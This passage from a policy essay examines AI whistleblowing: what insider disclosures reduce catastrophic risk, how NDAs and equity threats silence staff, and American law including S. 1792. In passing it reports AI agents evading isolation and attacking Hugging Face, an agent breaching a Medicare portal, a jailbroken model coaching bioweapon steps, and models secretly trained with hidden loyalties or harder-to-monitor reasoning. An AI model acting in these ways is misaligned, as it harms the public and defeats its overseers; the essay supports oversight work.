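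The EU's AI Act gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident and two days to report the most severe ones. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when. If the incident counts as serious, an employee who knew when OpenAI learned of it could tell the Commission whether the company had met its deadline, without revealing anything about how the models work.

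On 16 September OpenAI published a voluntary policy on disclosing such behaviour, along with six reports of earlier cases. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI as admitting that its previous disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". Any employee can now flag a case. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI aims to publish simple cases in six business days and those that need a little more investigation in 12.

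OpenAI's policy sets no fixed timetable for complex cases, including those in which the company may need to notify an outside party. The Medicare breach would presumably have been one of these cases, which are the ones that most need a deadline. Senior safety leaders decide which cases to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. An employee whose case they turned down would know about a case that no published report mentioned.

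### Risky internal use and less readable models

Companies use their newest models internally before release, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public version will have. The agent in the Medicare case was one of these models. Evidence of risky use might be a record of what an unreleased model can access and change, together with a staff warning that nobody could monitor it properly. If a new design makes a model's reasoning harder to follow, the evidence would be an internal comparison of how much misbehaviour monitors miss under the old and new designs.

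Executives or the board could restrict the model's access or order more monitoring. Large developers already send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every quarter, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. An insider could usefully report a risk that the company played down in its summary or never assessed.

Whistleblowers have a harder time influencing design choices, because few rules cover them and companies settle them long before launch. OpenAI itself disclosed that Astra's written reasoning reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's did. By then the model was about to reach customers, and an insider had nothing to add about the basic fact. Disclosing this six months earlier could have started an argument while the company could still change the design. Even then, a rival might have adopted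 the design first, which is partly why researchers spent 2026 arguing over a joint commitment.

### Hidden loyalties and plans to seize power

A model has a hidden loyalty if it has been secretly trained to favour one person or group. It would look like an ordinary product to anyone who didn't know about the training. If much of a government relied on such a model, it might give its maker's enemies slightly worse advice, or follow an illegal order from someone it was trained to favour.

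Evidence could be a batch of training examples whose purpose nobody will explain, a training run missing from the usual records, or a version of the model that only two or three people are allowed to inspect. Evidence of a plan to seize power might be a request to build a model that obeys one official and ignores legal limits. Engineers might notice these things without understanding them. The disclosure would perhaps be most useful to other engineers, who could search the training data and test the model for the suspected behaviour.

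The right recipient for a report depends on who is under suspicion. If it is the chief executive, the report could go to the board or a regulator. If it is people in the government, a legislature or court would be safer than an agency they control, and publication might be the only option left. A legislature could hold hearings, and an army or ministry could stop using the model.

A plot to overthrow a government is a crime nearly everywhere, but the AI rules barely address it. Kodama and Chen list the dangers that large developers must manage under SB 53, which include mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and AI that evades human control. The Code of Practice has a similar list that also includes harmful manipulation. Neither list includes people taking power with an AI that follows their orders. Ganz and Koch recommend that whistleblower laws protect reports of grave danger whatever its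 cause, which would cover this case without anyone having to foresee the details.

### Four tests of a disclosure

A fact of any of these six kinds can still be useless to the person who receives it. Four tests help predict whether a disclosure will do any good.

To bear on catastrophic risk, a disclosure has to tell its recipient something new. Whether it does depends on the recipient, since much that is common knowledge in San Francisco would surprise an official in Canberra.

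A disclosure has to be checkable. Anyone could read the messages on the German wiki. Services Australia confirmed the security hole in its portal five days after OpenAI's email, because the email described how the agent had got in. An account of what an executive said in a private meeting is much harder to confirm unless somebody took notes.

A disclosure has to be actionable, meaning that a useful step exists and the recipient has the power and skill to take it. Bullock and Arnold expect that, by default, governments will have no clear chain of command for handling such reports, so officials may ignore important ones. They propose a dedicated office or hotline. Ganz and Koch add that the receiving agency needs staff, or ready access to experts, who can judge a technical claim.

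Finally, a disclosure has to arrive in time. European law gives authorities seven days to acknowledge a whistleblower's report and three months to provide substantive feedback, according to Ganz and Koch. That is three times as long as OpenAI kept quiet about the Medicare breach. Three months might be quick enough for a report about a badly written framework, but the agents in the Hugging Face case went from their first message to an attack in less than a week.

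### Putting the tests together

Once an insider has decided to speak, the expected effect on a particular risk is roughly a product:

Net reduction in risk = probability true and new × probability believed × probability acted on × share of the risk removed − harm of disclosing

Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have held, as with the five links from knowledge to lower risk. Novelty is part of the first factor, and checkability mainly affects the second. Whether anyone can act and whether there is still time affect the last two.

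Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employee tells a regulator that too many people can copy a model's weights. There is an 80 per cent chance that this is both true and news to the regulator, a 60 per cent chance that the regulator then believes it, and a 30 per cent chance that the regulator then gets the company to restrict access. Restricting access would remove 10 per cent of the risk of theft. The expected reduction from the disclosure is therefore 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 10% = 1.44 per cent of that risk, before subtracting any harm the disclosure causes.

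The next table changes one factor at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Factor | Starting value | Risk removed if it rises by 10 points | Risk removed if it reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and new | 80% | 1.62% | 1.80% |
| Believed | 60% | 1.68% | 2.40% |
| Acted on | 30% | 1.92% | 4.80% |
| Share of risk removed | 10% | 2.88% | 14.40% |

Doubling any factor doubles the result, so the lowest factor, here the share of the risk removed, usually has the most room for improvement. An insider who knows several things should generally report the one whose remedy would remove the most risk, even if another is easier to prove. But no single disclosure will remove all of a risk, and the share depends largely on what the insider happens to know. Among the three probabilities, the chance that somebody acts matters most in this example. Governments can raise it by giving an agency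 the staff and legal power to respond. Better documents would mostly raise the chance that the whistleblower is believed, which was already higher.

Even a 1.44 per cent reduction in risk can save many lives when the potential harm is large. If a theft had a 1 per cent chance of leading to a million deaths, again an invented figure, the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths. Removing 1.44 per cent of that risk would save 144 lives on average.

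The harm from publishing a secret, unlike the benefit, does not depend on whether officials believe the story. Suppose a confidential report has a 30 per cent chance of prompting action, and going public raises that to 50 per cent. Publication then has a benefit of 2.4 per cent, but if it also helps thieves enough to add back 1.5 per cent of the risk, the net gain is 0.9 per cent. A confidential report that does 0.1 per cent worth of harm has a net gain of 1.34 per cent, so it is the better choice even though it is less likely to lead to action. Publication would be better for a fact as harmless as the date on which OpenAI learned of the German wiki.

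### The harm a disclosure can do

The most obvious danger is disclosing technical details. To show that a new design hides a model's reasoning, an insider might explain how the design works, and a rival could then build it. A transcript in which a model explains how to make a weapon is evidence of danger, but it also gives readers the instructions. In the Medicare case, early publicity could have pointed hackers to a security hole that was still open, and Information Age reports that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

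Much of this harm is avoidable. An insider can usually describe a danger without explaining how to cause it, and the government office that Bullock and Arnold propose would lower the risk of trade secrets reaching competitors.

False alarms do a different sort of damage, because officials who spend months on a report that turns out to be wrong will probably be slower to believe the next one. Legal protection for the person who was mistaken doesn't prevent this. If a false alarm cut the chance of being believed in the example from 60 to 40 per cent, the next employee's report would remove 0.96 per cent of the risk instead of 1.44 per cent.

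The third drawback is that companies may respond by recording less and telling fewer people. A manager who fears leaks can ask to hear a worrying result by phone instead of in writing, or remove half the members of a discussion group. Each step leaves fewer people able to notice a danger, and shuts out colleagues who would have dealt with it quietly.

Contact with outsiders may also suffer. According to Koch, Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, says he was told that the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI disputes that safety concerns played any part in the dismissals. A company that traced a leak to one outside evaluator could also shut out all of them.

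Legal duties limit how far a company can go in reducing its written records. Signatories of the Code of Practice must analyse the root cause of a serious incident and keep the documentation for at least five years. They could not lawfully go without these reports, though they could still write them with little detail.

There is also some evidence that exposure makes companies share more. OpenAI published its disclosure policy and the six earlier cases 12 days after the German wiki story broke, though it had presumably been working on some of this already. It chose which cases to include and left out the Medicare breach, although it had emailed Services Australia six days before. This is understandable, since the agency had only just confirmed the hole in its portal. But people outside OpenAI and the Australian government learned of the breach only when Australia's prime minister announced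 it a week later.

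## Contracts, equity and security rules that keep employees silent

Employees of frontier AI companies usually sign confidentiality terms when they join, before they know anything worth reporting, and some sign stricter terms when they leave. These contracts can bar employees from disclosing evidence of a danger, even if the danger breaks no law.

### How the instruments work

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids an employee from sharing the company's confidential information. If the employee does, the company can dismiss them, sue for damages, or ask a court to order them to stop. The definition in GAO's *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, covers trade secrets, procedures and "other internal or proprietary matters". That phrase is broad enough to include a worrying test result as well as a model's design.

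A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even when it relies only on public facts. A former employee who signed one could describe the company's published safety framework but might breach the clause by calling it inadequate.

Some agreements also forbid signers from revealing that the agreement exists. Outsiders then can't tell whether a former employee has no complaints or has signed away the right to make them. Departing colleagues can't find out what others signed, or whether anyone got better terms.

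A forced arbitration clause requires an employee to take disputes with the company to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The hearing is usually closed, with no jury and few grounds for appeal. A company can also use arbitration to enforce other clauses in the contract. In March 2025 Meta went to arbitration against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who had published a critical memoir after signing a non-disparagement clause. An emergency arbitrator temporarily barred her from promoting the book. She still testified to a US Senate subcommittee the next month.

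The most expensive threat usually concerns equity. Staff at a private company earn shares over several years but can't sell them on a stock exchange. They depend on tender offers, and the company decides when to hold one and who may take part. It can therefore hurt a former employee by excluding them from the next sale, even if they keep all their shares. Sayidali and colleagues warn that a court might consider the value of private equity too speculative, which would make the loss hard to recover.

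### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI combined several of these instruments in the documents it gave to departing staff. According to press reports, the only warning in the employment contract was that people who refused to sign a general release when they left would lose even their vested equity. A general release is normally a promise not to sue, but OpenAI's version also barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. A separation letter gave them 60 days to sign or lose their vested equity. Vox, the news site that broke the story, found two cases in which the deadline was seven days.

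Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who had urged Altman to "pivot to safety", left in April 2024 and refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk. Unlike colleagues who had signed, he was not bound by the secrecy clause, so he could tell people why he had refused.

Kelsey Piper of Vox reported the terms on 17 May. In a passage reproduced by Willison, a software developer and blogger, she wrote that people could lose all their vested equity if they declined to sign the agreement, or if they signed and later broke it. Altman replied the next day in a statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He conceded that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but said that OpenAI had never used it, that he had not known about it, and that he was embarrassed.

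Within days Vox published documents that made this harder to accept. Jason Kwon had signed the letter with the 60-day deadline, and Altman had signed papers giving the company broad power over employees' equity. Executives sometimes sign things they haven't read, so the signatures don't prove that Altman knew. Even if OpenAI never took anyone's equity, the threat could still persuade people to sign.

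OpenAI then wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from their non-disparagement terms, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them. Kokotajlo therefore kept the equity he had risked. A commenter on the LessWrong post *OpenAI fallout* doubted that every former employee had received the message, and pointed out that anyone still under the agreement could not say so. Piper later wrote that she was confident OpenAI had withdrawn the terms widely.

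In July 2024, whistleblowers complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. According to The Washington Post, which obtained a letter about the complaint, they alleged that the company's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements broke federal rules. They said the agreements required staff to get OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and to give up any financial award for whistleblowing. They also said the non-disparagement terms made no exception for reports to the SEC. The whistleblowers asked the agency to inspect all such agreements and fine OpenAI for each improper one. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process.

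Losing the award could matter a great deal to someone with equity at risk. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. An award would replace $2 million of equity only if the employee's report led to between $6.7 million and $20 million in collected penalties, depending on the percentage paid.

Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman about the same allegations. Grassley's office cites such agreements as a reason for his whistleblower bill, whose protections employees could not waive by contract. No SEC penalty against OpenAI appears to be public.

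### What the companies say now

The main AI companies have made different promises about these terms, and some promises are narrow. For example, when OpenAI released former employees from non-disparagement agreements in May 2024, it left mutual agreements in force.

In July 2024 Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement clauses. He said the company would not enforce them and that anyone who had signed one was free to say so. In the October 2024 version of its safety framework, Anthropic promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop people from raising safety concerns or from revealing that the clause existed.

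Google's promise not to enforce the lifelong clause in its British DeepMind contracts is weaker than deleting it, because later management could decide to enforce it. The Wynn-Williams case shows that Meta has been willing to enforce its terms. In the August 2025 version of its risk management framework, xAI said that employees have whistleblower protections when they report concerns about imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. That statement doesn't cover public criticism or dangers that are serious but not imminent.

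### Why an unenforceable clause still works

A court might well have refused to enforce OpenAI's exit agreement. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex-employees*, one commenter argued that it failed basic tests of contract law: both sides must understand what they are agreeing to, and a new promise needs something new in return. According to the commenter, employees who expected an ordinary release were given a lifelong gag clause, and in return they received only equity they had already earned. The commenter had not seen the contracts or researched Californian law, so this was an informed guess.

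But an employee who fully accepted that argument might still have signed. If a lawyer is 95 per cent sure that a company can't lawfully take an employee's $2 million, refusing to sign still carries an expected loss of $100,000, before legal fees. An employee who has no lawyer and thinks the company has a 50 per cent chance of being able to take the money faces an expected loss of $1 million. Good legal advice cuts the expected loss by nine-tenths in this example, but the remaining $100,000 would still frighten many people.

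Most of the specialists GAO interviewed said that overly restrictive or unclear NDAs discourage people from reporting. Courts will probably not enforce broadly worded NDAs, but the employees covered by them may not know that. Some specialists said that the cost of lawyers and the fear of a long court fight also keep people quiet.

The most direct evidence came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which investigates deceptive business practices and unfair competition. Its officials said that some potential witnesses had refused to cooperate or limited what they said because of an NDA. Others talked only after alerting the company under investigation, as some NDAs require, so the company could prepare its answers.

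GAO chose the organisations it interviewed by judgement and did not measure how many reports NDAs prevent. Its study was not about AI companies. But the FTC officials were describing their own investigations, so their account is stronger evidence than a general impression.

A law can reduce the uncertainty by making companies tell staff what they may say. Under California's Silenced No More Act, since 2022, an exit agreement with a non-disparagement clause must state that the employee may still disclose unlawful acts in the workplace. That would help someone reporting fraud or harassment more than someone worried about a dangerous but lawful training run.

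### Rule 21F-17

Of the four federal agencies GAO examined, only the SEC reported taking action against companies for restrictive NDAs. It relies on its Rule 21F-17, which prohibits any action to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible securities law violation. Imposing a restrictive agreement can itself break the rule, so the SEC doesn't need to show that anyone stayed silent because of it.

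In its first case under the rule, in 2015, the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000. KBR had warned witnesses in internal investigations that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter with outsiders without its lawyers' approval. The SEC did not know of anyone the warning had actually stopped from reporting to it. The rule also covers private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over exit agreements in which staff gave up whistleblower awards.

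By November 2024 the SEC had brought 32 actions over attempts to impede reporting, including a record 11 in the 2024 fiscal year. J.P. Morgan Securities paid the largest penalty, $18 million, over agreements with clients rather than employees. For a company with $5 billion in annual revenue, a penalty of that size would be only 0.36 per cent of revenue.

The rule protects only communication with the SEC about securities law. An employee could use it to report that a company had lied to investors about its safeguards, but not to take a purely technical warning to another agency or a newspaper. The SEC also can't give a dismissed employee their job back, although the employee may be able to sue for reinstatement under a separate law.

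How strictly the SEC enforces the rule depends on who runs the agency. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), the law firm Debevoise's advice to companies, says that the SEC has emphasized such cases less under the Trump administration. It still tells clients to check their severance agreements, codes of conduct and even training materials against the rule, and warns that a future administration could pursue securities fraud committed now. Companies that take this advice might remove the clauses without first being fined.

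### The trade-secret immunity

An employee with evidence of danger may also hold a trade secret, such as details of a model's design. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity under federal and state trade-secret law for certain disclosures (18 U.S.C. 1833(b)).

The immunity covers an employee who discloses the secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The employee can also reach the official indirectly, for instance through a lawyer. The immunity also covers secrets in court documents filed under seal, which the public can't read. An employee who sues over retaliation can give the secret to their lawyer and use it in the case on similar terms.

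Companies must mention the immunity in contracts that govern confidential information, or refer to a policy that explains it. Otherwise they can't recover extra damages or legal fees from an employee who never received the notice.

The immunity does not cover disclosures to the press because information permanently loses its trade secret status once it is public. An official who receives a design in confidence can investigate while the company keeps its advantage over rivals. An employee can still talk to a journalist about misconduct without revealing a trade secret, but would have to rely on other laws to defend against a claim for breach of an NDA.

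The table compares the immunity with Rule 21F-17. It is an inference from their wording, and courts have not settled every case.

| Who receives the information | Does Rule 21F-17 protect the contact? | Does the trade-secret immunity apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The SEC, about a possible securities violation | Yes | Yes, if in confidence |
| Another American official, about a suspected violation of law | No | Yes, if in confidence |
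| An American official, about a danger that breaks no law | No | Probably not |
| A lawyer, to report a suspected violation | Not directly | Yes, if in confidence |
| The European AI Office or another foreign authority | No | Apparently not |
| An outside evaluator such as METR | No | No |
| A journalist | No | No |

The immunity's gap for lawful dangers is probably the most serious one for catastrophic risk. An engineer who thinks a legal design will make a model impossible to monitor can't be sure the immunity covers explaining that design to an official. The immunity also doesn't excuse breaking into a file the employee had no right to open.

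### The companies' case for secrecy

Companies have good reason to bind their staff to secrecy, because someone could steal model weights or copy a design. Nondisclosure agreements also help a company keep its rights over trade secrets, which the law protects only if their owner has taken reasonable measures to keep them secret.

The threat from insiders is real. In October 2026 Senator Jim Banks wrote to the defence secretary that a malicious insider could steal model weights, expose military uses of AI, or plant a hidden weakness in a defence system. IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models* notes that he cited the case of a former Google engineer who was convicted in January of stealing AI secrets to benefit businesses in China. Banks identified no new case of espionage at the companies that supply the military. Others share his concern about theft. ExecutiveGov's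 *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems* describes another bill, which would have the National Security Agency advise on protecting advanced AI from foreign spies.

These arguments support strict rules about weights, designs and security flaws. They give much less support to a lifelong ban on criticism, which applies even to facts that are already public. A clause that keeps the agreement itself secret protects no technology. A company could drop both the ban and the secrecy clause and still keep its NDA.

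### S. 5601 and the search for insider threats

Security rules can silence people even when their contracts allow them to speak. Banks and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, on 29 September 2026. It would apply to companies that have or are seeking at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). The companies must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years, or use a model from a company that did.

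These suppliers would have to tell the Pentagon how they vet staff, control access and guard against insider threats, and confirm the information at least every 90 days. They would also have to say who has access to model weights (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). They would have to report an incident such as the theft of weights within 72 hours, and a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model within seven days of finding it material.

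Suppose an engineer copies an internal audit showing that too many people can access a model's weights, and plans to send it to the SEC. Software that looks for unusual downloads would flag the engineer as it would a spy. If the company treated the download as an acute national security risk, under S. 5601 it would have to report a suspected theft to the Pentagon within three days, perhaps before anyone knew the engineer's purpose. The investigation could expose a whistleblower who had not yet reported anything. Companies can already search for leakers without a new law, as OpenAI did in 2026 when it demanded to see researchers' private messages, but the bill would give suppliers another reason to search.

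The bill could also make some whistleblowing unnecessary, because suppliers would have to report cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without instructions. If such a rule had applied in June 2026, OpenAI might have had to tell the Pentagon that its agents were getting around their isolation, weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. But the company would have decided for itself whether the problem was material, and an employee who disagreed would still have needed a safe way to say so.

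The defence secretary would write the detailed regulations and could state in them that a protected disclosure is not a security incident. Federal plans for agencies' own insider-threat programmes offer a precedent, since they call for telling monitored employees about safeguards against misuse, including retaliation against whistleblowers. A related House amendment, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Jackson, 2026), calls for voluntary guidance on vetting, monitoring and "anomaly detection" but does not mention whistleblowers.

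Another proposal would combine an incident-reporting system at the Pentagon with whistleblower protections. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* (2026), a law firm's commentary, objects that contractors might become less willing to share unfinished models with the government. That would be a drawback, because officials would see problems later.

On 20 November 2026, President Trump signed an order that requires federal contractors to notify the White House immediately of congressional requests about their dealings with the executive branch. National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026) explains that the order leaves existing whistleblower protections intact but doesn't mention employees, so managers may not know how to treat someone who has spoken to a committee. If that person's tip led the committee to question the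 company, the company would have to notify the White House, even if the tip was about the White House's own use of AI.

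## Existing American law and the pending federal bill

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Congress has protected workers one sector at a time, from nuclear energy in 1978 to airlines in 2000 and Wall Street in 2010, as Luskin recounts in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. It has not done this for AI, so an employee who reports a concern about a model has to rely on a law written for something else.

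A hypothetical engineer tests models at a private AI company in San Francisco. With a little jailbreaking (wording requests so the model doesn't refuse them), she gets the company's next model to coach novices through most of the steps of making a biological weapon. The company plans to release the model in three weeks and believes its filters will catch such requests, but she thinks the filters are easy to evade. No law forbids the release. Her manager has heard her out and disagrees, so she wants to tell a federal official.

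LawAI, a legal research institute, describes a very similar case in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* and considers it obvious that the law should protect such a person, though current law mostly doesn't.

### The general statutes

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron accounting scandal, mainly protects staff of publicly traded companies. It covers them when they report shareholder fraud, some other frauds, or breaches of SEC rules to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. It doesn't protect the engineer, because her company is private and she is reporting a danger rather than fraud.

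The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also applies to private employers and awards double back pay. But it protects only whistleblowers who report a possible breach of securities law to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice-president at the property company Digital Realty Trust, said the company fired him after he told senior managers about suspected violations. He had not yet told the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation did not cover him, because the act defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC.

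The ruling puts staff of private companies at risk if they raise concerns internally first, as company policies usually encourage them to do. If an employee reports investor fraud internally and is fired that afternoon, she generally can't use Dodd-Frank because she hasn't gone to the SEC, or Sarbanes-Oxley because her employer isn't public.

The False Claims Act, a Civil War law against cheating the government, lets private people sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. It also forbids retaliation against employees and contractors who try to stop the fraud. According to Justice Department figures cited by Luskin, whistleblowers' tips led to about 70 per cent of the civil fraud money recovered between 1987 and 2023, nearly $53 billion. The engineer's company has not cheated the government, so this law doesn't help her either.

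LawAI calls section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code the most important existing protection for staff at frontier companies, most of which have their headquarters in the state. It covers reports of a breach of any federal, state or local law, whether the employee makes them to a government agency or inside the company. The employee can be wrong, as long as she has reasonable cause to believe that someone broke a law. The engineer doesn't believe that, so she has no protection under this section. (SB 53, California's newer AI law, might protect her separately, depending on her job.)

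If she did the same work in a New York office, the answer would probably change. Since 2022, section 740 of the New York Labor Law has protected employees who report an activity they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the activity is legal. She would normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell her supervisor before going to a public body, which she has done. Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among states, but LawAI notes that Illinois also protects people who report such dangers in good faith. Two colleagues who ran the same test and emailed the same official could therefore have different rights if one worked in New York and the other in San Francisco.

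### Government contracts and investors

A federal contract with her employer would probably help the engineer most. 41 U.S.C. 4712 protects employees of civilian agencies' contractors, and 10 U.S.C. 4701 protects employees of Pentagon and NASA contractors. Both cover reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no law has been broken. She could report to a member of Congress, an agency's inspector general, or someone at the company whose job includes investigating misconduct, among others.

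These laws mostly concern waste and abuse in government contracts, so her company could argue that a commercial release has nothing to do with its contract. They also exclude much of the work done for intelligence agencies. Still, they make the gap in federal law considerably smaller for a company that sells to the government, and Sayidali and colleagues leave them out of their account of the gaps.

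The False Claims Act could also apply if the company had a government contract. If it promised the Pentagon that it would test the model for biological risks, then skipped the tests and sent a bill, the government could recover three times its loss. A person who sues on the government's behalf usually receives 15 to 30 per cent of the recovery, so on a $10 million loss the engineer could receive between $4.5 million and $9 million. But such cases often take years and end in a payment long after the model has reached the public.

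The company might instead have misled investors, for example by telling them that it sells only models that have passed a biological-risk test, when this one had failed. The engineer could then report possible securities fraud to the SEC. Dodd-Frank would protect her if she reported it in writing before the company retaliated. Luskin describes the act as helping employees of companies that are publicly traded or registered with the SEC, but the rules against securities fraud also apply when a private company sells shares.

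If the company went public, Sarbanes-Oxley would protect her internal reports of shareholder fraud too. The company would also have to regularly disclose the risks to its business, which would give her more statements to compare with the test results. If all those statements were accurate, she would have no more protection than before.

The table sums up her position under these laws. It is an inference from their wording and from court rulings.

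| Law | Does it protect her report as it stands? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | No | The company is publicly traded and her report concerns fraud or a breach of SEC rules |
| Dodd-Frank | No | The company misled investors and she tells the SEC before it retaliates |
| False Claims Act | No | The company took government money under a false promise |
| Federal contractor laws | No | The company has a federal contract and she goes to a recipient on the list |
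| California Labor Code 1102.5 | No | She has reasonable cause to believe the release breaks a law |
| New York Labor Law 740 | No, because she works in California | She works in New York |

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced a bill that would make most of these distinctions irrelevant. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or S. 1792, covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It counts any business that pays them for work as an employer, so it would apply to a hospital that uses AI as well as a company that trains it.

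The bill protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". The first is a lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI, by theft or otherwise. For example, an employee who knew that too many people could copy a model's weights could report this before any theft. The second is any breach of federal law connected with AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

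Sayidali and colleagues summarise the second half of that definition as protecting people who disclose a danger. The U.S. Senate text is slightly narrower, because it concerns the company's failure to deal with the danger. When the engineer first finds the alarming result, the company has not yet failed to do anything, so its lawyers could argue that her first email to her manager would not be covered by the bill. By the time she goes to an official, the company has heard the warning and decided to release the model anyway, which is much closer to what the bill describes.

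She would also have to show that the danger was substantial and specific, or that she reasonably believed it was. Federal employees already work under this standard. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior*, a 2010 case about the former head of the US Park Police, a federal appeals court considered how likely, how soon and how serious the harm would be. The engineer has a good case on timing and seriousness. Likelihood is harder to show, because a model that coaches novices leads to deaths only if someone wants to build the weapon and can get the materials.

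Suppose a whistleblower puts the chance of an attack that kills a million people at one in a thousand. That is 1,000 expected deaths, far more than from many dangers that regulators take seriously. But a judge might find that the danger isn't substantial because the attack almost certainly won't happen. A law for AI whistleblowers could prevent this by specifying that a small chance of enormous harm counts as substantial, but S. 1792 has no such provision.

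### Who she could tell

The engineer could report to the attorney general, to a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or to any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, she could go to her supervisor or to anyone she reasonably believes has the authority to act. The bill also protects people who testify or help with an official investigation.

The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. The bill would therefore not have settled the dispute over Tomek Korbak, the researcher who said OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. Some parts of the government might not qualify either. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has tested AI models for the government, but it sets standards and is not a regulator. The engineer would be safer sending her results to the Justice Department, even though the institute's scientists might understand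 them better than anyone there.

The pending federal bill protects only "lawful" acts, so it might not protect an employee who reveals a trade secret while reporting a danger that breaks no law. The federal trade-secret immunity probably doesn't cover such a report. The employee could lower the risk by telling officials what the model did in tests and leaving out how it works. Congress could remove most of the risk by extending the immunity to any report the bill protects.

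### If the company fires her

The engineer would first file a complaint with the Labor Department under the procedure Congress created for airline workers. She would have to show that her report contributed to her dismissal. The company could still win if it proved by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. If the department hadn't made a final decision within 180 days, and the delay wasn't due to her bad faith, she could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury.

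The Legal 500 describes the bill as giving whistleblowers six years to file a claim. That limit applies only to the lawsuit, which must follow a complaint to the Labor Department. The bill adopts the airline rules for that complaint, and they allow 90 days. An engineer who spent four months looking for a lawyer would apparently have missed that deadline, and many people would not know about it until it had passed. The drafters could fix this by writing a longer deadline into the bill.

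A whistleblower who won her case under the bill would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost wages with interest, and compensation that included her legal costs. The bill offers no reward like the SEC's.

No contract could waive these rights, and the company couldn't force an employee into arbitration before she sought help from the department or a court. That would better protect someone who had signed a broad NDA when she joined.

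None of this would delay the release, since the engineer has three weeks and the Labor Department has six months. The bill also doesn't require the official who receives her report to read it, answer it or do anything about the model. The bill would make her more willing to send the report, which is valuable, but somebody else would still need the power to act on it.

### What critics would add

S. 1792 helps people who have already blown the whistle more than people who are still deciding whether to. Under the bill, a company could still use unenforceable clauses to frighten staff into silence without penalty. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to copy the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which penalises this practice. This seems the most valuable of their proposals, because it would help employees who never consult a lawyer.

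Sayidali and colleagues also object that the bill leaves out unpaid testers. If an academic found the same biological danger while using free access the company had granted, the company could close the account, and the bill would give the academic no remedy. They accept that companies may fairly cut off people who break the terms of service, but they worry that a company could use the same terms to get rid of someone with an inconvenient result. Even paid outsiders would have limited protection, because the bill's definition of an employer depends on who pays. The bill would protect an evaluator on METR's payroll from retaliation by METR, but apparently not from retaliation by an AI company that barred her from its systems.

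The bill's most expensive gap may be equity. The bill bans discrimination in the terms of employment "or post-employment", which might cover excluding a former employee from a tender offer. Sayidali and colleagues doubt that courts would reliably read it that way, and propose adding a sentence that names equity clawbacks as retaliation.

Suppose the engineer earns $300,000 a year, spends two years out of work, and loses $2 million in vested equity, for a total loss of $2.6 million. Double back pay would bring her $1.2 million, leaving her $1.4 million worse off if the court refused to put a value on the shares. If the court also awarded her the value of the shares, she would receive $3.2 million. The decision about the equity would matter more to her than the doubling of her back pay, because the shares are worth $2 million and the doubling adds $600,000.

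Luskin would extend the definition of an AI violation to include a company ignoring its own safety procedures. Her example is OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni in 2024. The change could tempt companies to write weaker procedures, as SB 53's fines might, but the federal bill's danger standard would still cover the worst cases.

LawAI recommends a hotline or a government office whose job is to receive reports about AI. S. 1792 lists people who may receive a report but gives none of them that job. The engineer could therefore lose much of her three weeks to a delay like the one that followed OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach.

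### Objections to wider protection

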